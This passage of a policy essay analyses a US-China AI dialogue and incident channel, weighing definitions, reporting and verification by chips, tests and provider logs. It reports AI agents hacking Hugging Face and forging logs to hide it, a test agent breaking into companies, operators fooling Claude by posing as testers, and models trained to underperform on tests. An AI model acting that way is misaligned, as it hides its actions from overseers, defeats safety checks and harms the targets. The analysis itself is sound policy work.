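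Four days later, hours before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The next night the White House announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

The presidents met again in November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules on AI there and Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump's opposition to global rules does not rule out a deal with China.

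Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

| Item | Best evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Both governments published it in September |
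| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments published it in September |
| Memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries | China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides had agreed to sign one |
| AI labs share information to stop attacks | An anonymous source told Reuters that Washington had floated it |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent said in a speech that he expected it |
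| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said it in Shenzhen |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent said it on television |

### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House and China's State Council published separate accounts of the September agreement, as Obama's and Xi's governments had done in 2015 with their promise on commercial hacking. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages from the two accounts. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

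The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The administration uses it for AI in general, not only for systems far cleverer than people, so the difference is less serious than it looks. The two governments also promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. It is unclear whether the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen counted as that exchange.

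Neither passage mentions hacking. The channel would cover an intrusion by an AI agent only if both sides agreed to call it an incident.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Two days after the announcement, China's foreign ministry said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

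The two governments are closest on human control, which Xi has repeatedly called for and which matches the military understanding that Bessent described. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. A rule requiring human control would probably restrain hackers very little. In the 2025 campaign that used Claude, people chose the targets and approved each break-in, so the operators would have complied with such a rule even if they had been soldiers. As in the ceasefires, the word "military" may also exclude civilian agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security.

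Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that promise in their published accounts.

### What would count as an incident

When the White House announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what the two sides would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A week later, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process. The September agreement therefore seems to have left the procedure open.

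Bessent's description of the talks suggests a fairly narrow channel. According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), the talks covered AI agents that nobody controls and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological threats. His description does not include hacking by the two governments. The channel could help with a criminal gang using Artex, but probably not with Volt Typhoon, which Beijing denies directing.

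The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face shows how much would depend on the definition. According to Reuters, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models carried out the hack and forged logs to hide their activity. China had no obvious claim to a warning, because an American company's software had broken into a company based in New York. But Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face, and if the agents had reached a Chinese company's private files, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly.

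Bessent mentioned a more unusual case, in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The model and the victim were both Chinese, but an American company held the data. Only a rule requiring the recipient to report the transfer would have covered this case.

Beijing might also want a broader definition of an incident than Washington does. In September China's spy chief warned that AI could fuel information and "cognitive" warfare against the government. If an American chatbot spread rumours about the Communist Party, Chinese officials could call that an incident even though American officials would consider it free speech. The two governments could avoid this dispute by limiting the channel to unauthorised access to computers and disruption of them.

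### Who would report, and what a report gives away

The company that made or ran the agent would usually be the first to know of an accident. Bessent told Axios that the American government's reviews of AI models are voluntary, so Washington might depend on the company's goodwill to find out. A California law gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, which is longer than the original truce between the United States and Iran. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. Those rules apply mainly to the organisation that suffers the incident, so they would help Beijing complain before Washington had an explanation.

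Suppose a test agent from an American laboratory gets into a Chinese power company. To be useful, the American notice would have to identify the machines the agent reached and the software flaw it used. China's intelligence services could then use the same flaw against other countries until the software's maker fixed it. Beijing would also learn from the notice how good the laboratory's unreleased model is at hacking. An American official might reasonably send a vaguer message, but Chinese engineers would then be less likely to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

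A complaint also has a drawback for the country that makes it. If China reported an intruder that turned out to be the National Security Agency (NSA), the NSA would learn that its hackers had been caught and could change its methods.

Honest reporting also creates a problem for intelligence agencies. If the United States promptly explained every accident, China could infer from its silence about an intrusion that the intrusion was deliberate. The NSA would therefore have a reason to keep the government from answering some questions about real accidents, so that China could not draw that inference.

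### Laboratories that "police themselves"

Reuters reported that Washington wanted to ask AI laboratories in both countries, rather than the governments, to share information that would prevent AI-linked cyberattacks and to "police themselves."

Such sharing could help if, for example, Anthropic closed the account of a customer who was using Claude to write exploits for hospital software, and the customer moved to a Chinese provider the same afternoon. If Anthropic had sent that provider a description of the activity, including the internet addresses, cover story and order of requests, the provider could recognise the customer and refuse too. Banks and security companies already exchange this sort of information about fraud and malware.

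It should work best against criminals, whom both countries want to stop, and would work badly against state hackers. Anthropic blamed the 2025 campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group. A message about that group to a Chinese laboratory could easily have reached the group itself, because Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work. Chinese companies would have similar fears about American laboratories that sell to the Pentagon.

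The laboratories also distrust each other commercially. In June 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, of training its K3 model partly on the outputs of Anthropic's stronger Fable model, a practice called distillation. Reuters reported that Washington wanted to raise distillation in the same talks. A company that thinks a competitor copies its models will hesitate to explain how it detects abusive customers, since the explanation would help the competitor avoid detection.

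Stan reports that a more specific version was circulating, and links it to Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former chief research and strategy officer. In 2025, Thomas Friedman had described in *The New York Times* an idea of Mundie's that already went beyond information-sharing. AI systems would contain a "trust adjudicator", a component that checks each action against the law and widely shared norms before the system carries it out. The United States and China would agree on the standard and require it in AI products.

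If the newer version resembles that design, it would go beyond a warning system by trying to stop an attack before it started. But the adjudicator would have to distinguish an attack from a security test that uses the same commands, and operators have already fooled Claude by claiming to be testers. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer could also remove the adjudicator, or start from a model that never had one.

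### Beijing's interest in chips

China's main request was for the United States to loosen the export controls that keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips. Roytburg describes this as one of Xi's top requests in September. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said after the Manhattan talks that the two sides had left the controls out.

Because chips were not up for negotiation, the United States had little to offer China in return for concessions on hacking, such as inspections or shared records, which would require China to give up secrecy. The chip controls themselves restrain hacking only slightly, because the shortage is worst for training large models, and running a model for a hacking campaign takes far fewer chips.

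### What each side could check

The September agreement contains little to verify. Either government could tell whether officials met and whether someone responded on the channel, but not whether the other side had kept quiet about an incident. A promise not to use AI for certain attacks would require more verification.

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips, because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Governments could count chips as they leave the factory, register large data centres and look for unregistered ones by satellite or through their electricity use. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify what chips were being used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training process. Inspectors would take a sample of chips,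 rerun parts of the declared training and check whether the results matched the snapshots.

This could reveal a large secret training run, or confirm that a developer had described a declared one accurately. It would show little about a model's hacking ability, because a general model that learns to write good software also learns much of what it needs to break into software. It would also require China to trust chips that are mostly designed in the United States. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over suspicions that one of its products contained a hidden backdoor. Nvidia denied it.

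Inspectors could instead test finished models by having each one attack a practice network, with and without its safeguards, and recording how far it gets. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Agreed tests would be the first step towards such inspections. A test shows what a model can do but not how people later use it. A developer could also train a model to perform badly on the test.

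Records held by model providers come closest to showing that an attacker used AI. After an attack, the victim's government could give a provider the times and addresses involved, and a neutral expert could search for a customer whose requests matched them. The provider could also send the expert a short digital fingerprint of its records every day. Changing even one character of the records later would produce a different fingerprint, so the expert could detect tampering. The fingerprint would not reveal whether the provider had left out records before sending it.

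| Method | What it could show | What it would miss about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching data centres | That somebody is training a large model | What the model is for, and small computers that run it |
| Inspections and tests | How well a particular model can hack | How people use it afterwards, and models nobody declares |
| Provider records | Who asked for an intrusion, and what they asked for | Anyone who runs a model elsewhere |

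### Where the checks fail

Open-weight models leave no provider records to search, but they are easy to test. When a Chinese company publishes one, American experts can download and test it the same day without asking Beijing, and Chinese experts can do the same with American models, though other people will have copies by then.

Bessent argued that China had not realised how powerful its open models were. He said they were 80 or 90% as powerful as American ones and "without guardrails". But Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his staff from using them to defend the company, so they fought off the OpenAI agents with an open Chinese model. An agreement that kept strong open models from being published would have taken away that defence.

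A hacking campaign also uses too little computing power to monitor. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. A single server with eight newer chips can run the model. If hackers ran one such server throughout a two-week truce, they would use 8 × 24 × 14 = 2,688 chip-hours, about a thousandth of what the training took. Ten servers would use about 1%.

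One server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, too little for a satellite or an electricity company to notice. Even the training of V3 might escape a treaty, because outside estimates put it at around 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, below the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Lowering the limit would cover more models, but it would also cover hundreds of ordinary companies, and inspectors would still learn nothing about the hackers' server.

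Outsiders also cannot monitor a state's own secret models. An intelligence agency could take a published model, train it further on stolen data and its stock of exploits, and run it in a classified building. No provider would have records of this, and no government would let a rival's inspectors into the building. The agency might also buy a copy of a commercial model for its closed network, where the company that made it may be unable to see what it does.

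A verified agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore cover commercial models and the criminals who rent them, but not the two governments' best hackers, who matter most in a crisis over Taiwan.

### The Paris Call

France brought together a smaller group of six countries and ten companies, which signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

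The companies that signed could start sharing alerts without a treaty, because they hold the records. If such alerts had existed in September 2025, Anthropic could have warned OpenAI and Microsoft about the group using Claude while still closing that group's accounts.

The Call is weak because the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Google's test agent had broken into three real companies that May. The Call would not require anyone to alert DeepSeek, whose model the Vapor Panda hackers used. Others could still sign. The United States joined an earlier Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, three years after Emmanuel Macron launched it in 2018. That Call had no means of enforcement either, and it is hard to point to an attack that it prevented.

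### Whether a modest channel is worth having

The best argument for the channel is that AI makes accidental intrusions more likely, and two suspicious governments may mistake an accident for an attack. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warn that other states could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. If an American AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network during a dispute over Taiwan, a phone call would be slow, incomplete and hard to believe, but better than no call.

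American officials have a more self-interested reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that dialogue is how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going" with AI (Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing presumably learns something about American AI the same way.

Supporters can also argue that weak arrangements make stronger ones possible. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, and the first limits on the two countries' missiles followed in 1972. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council. Governments would first make small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then add a global alert system. Starting with alerts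 requires less trust, because neither side has to open anything to inspection, but it also gives each side less reason to believe the alerts.

Sceptics can point to how China has treated hotlines. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers, although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008. The memorandum on military crisis communications may address this, but ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) notes that China's one-page statement about it gave few details. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking also included a hotline, but Washington still ended up making its accusations in public.

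Neither government has promised to use the new channel. There is no published definition of an incident, no deadline and no named office on either side, and the 2024 Geneva talks did not lead to a second meeting. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, which an unused phone line does not create.

The channel does almost nothing to restrain state hacking, but it could help the two governments explain accidents if they settle a few practical matters. They would need to agree that an AI agent entering the other country's networks without permission is an incident, whoever released it, and adopt the one-day deadline suggested above for ceasefires. Each would also have to name an office that answers day and night and require its AI companies to report such an intrusion within hours, because otherwise its officials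 may learn of it from the other side.
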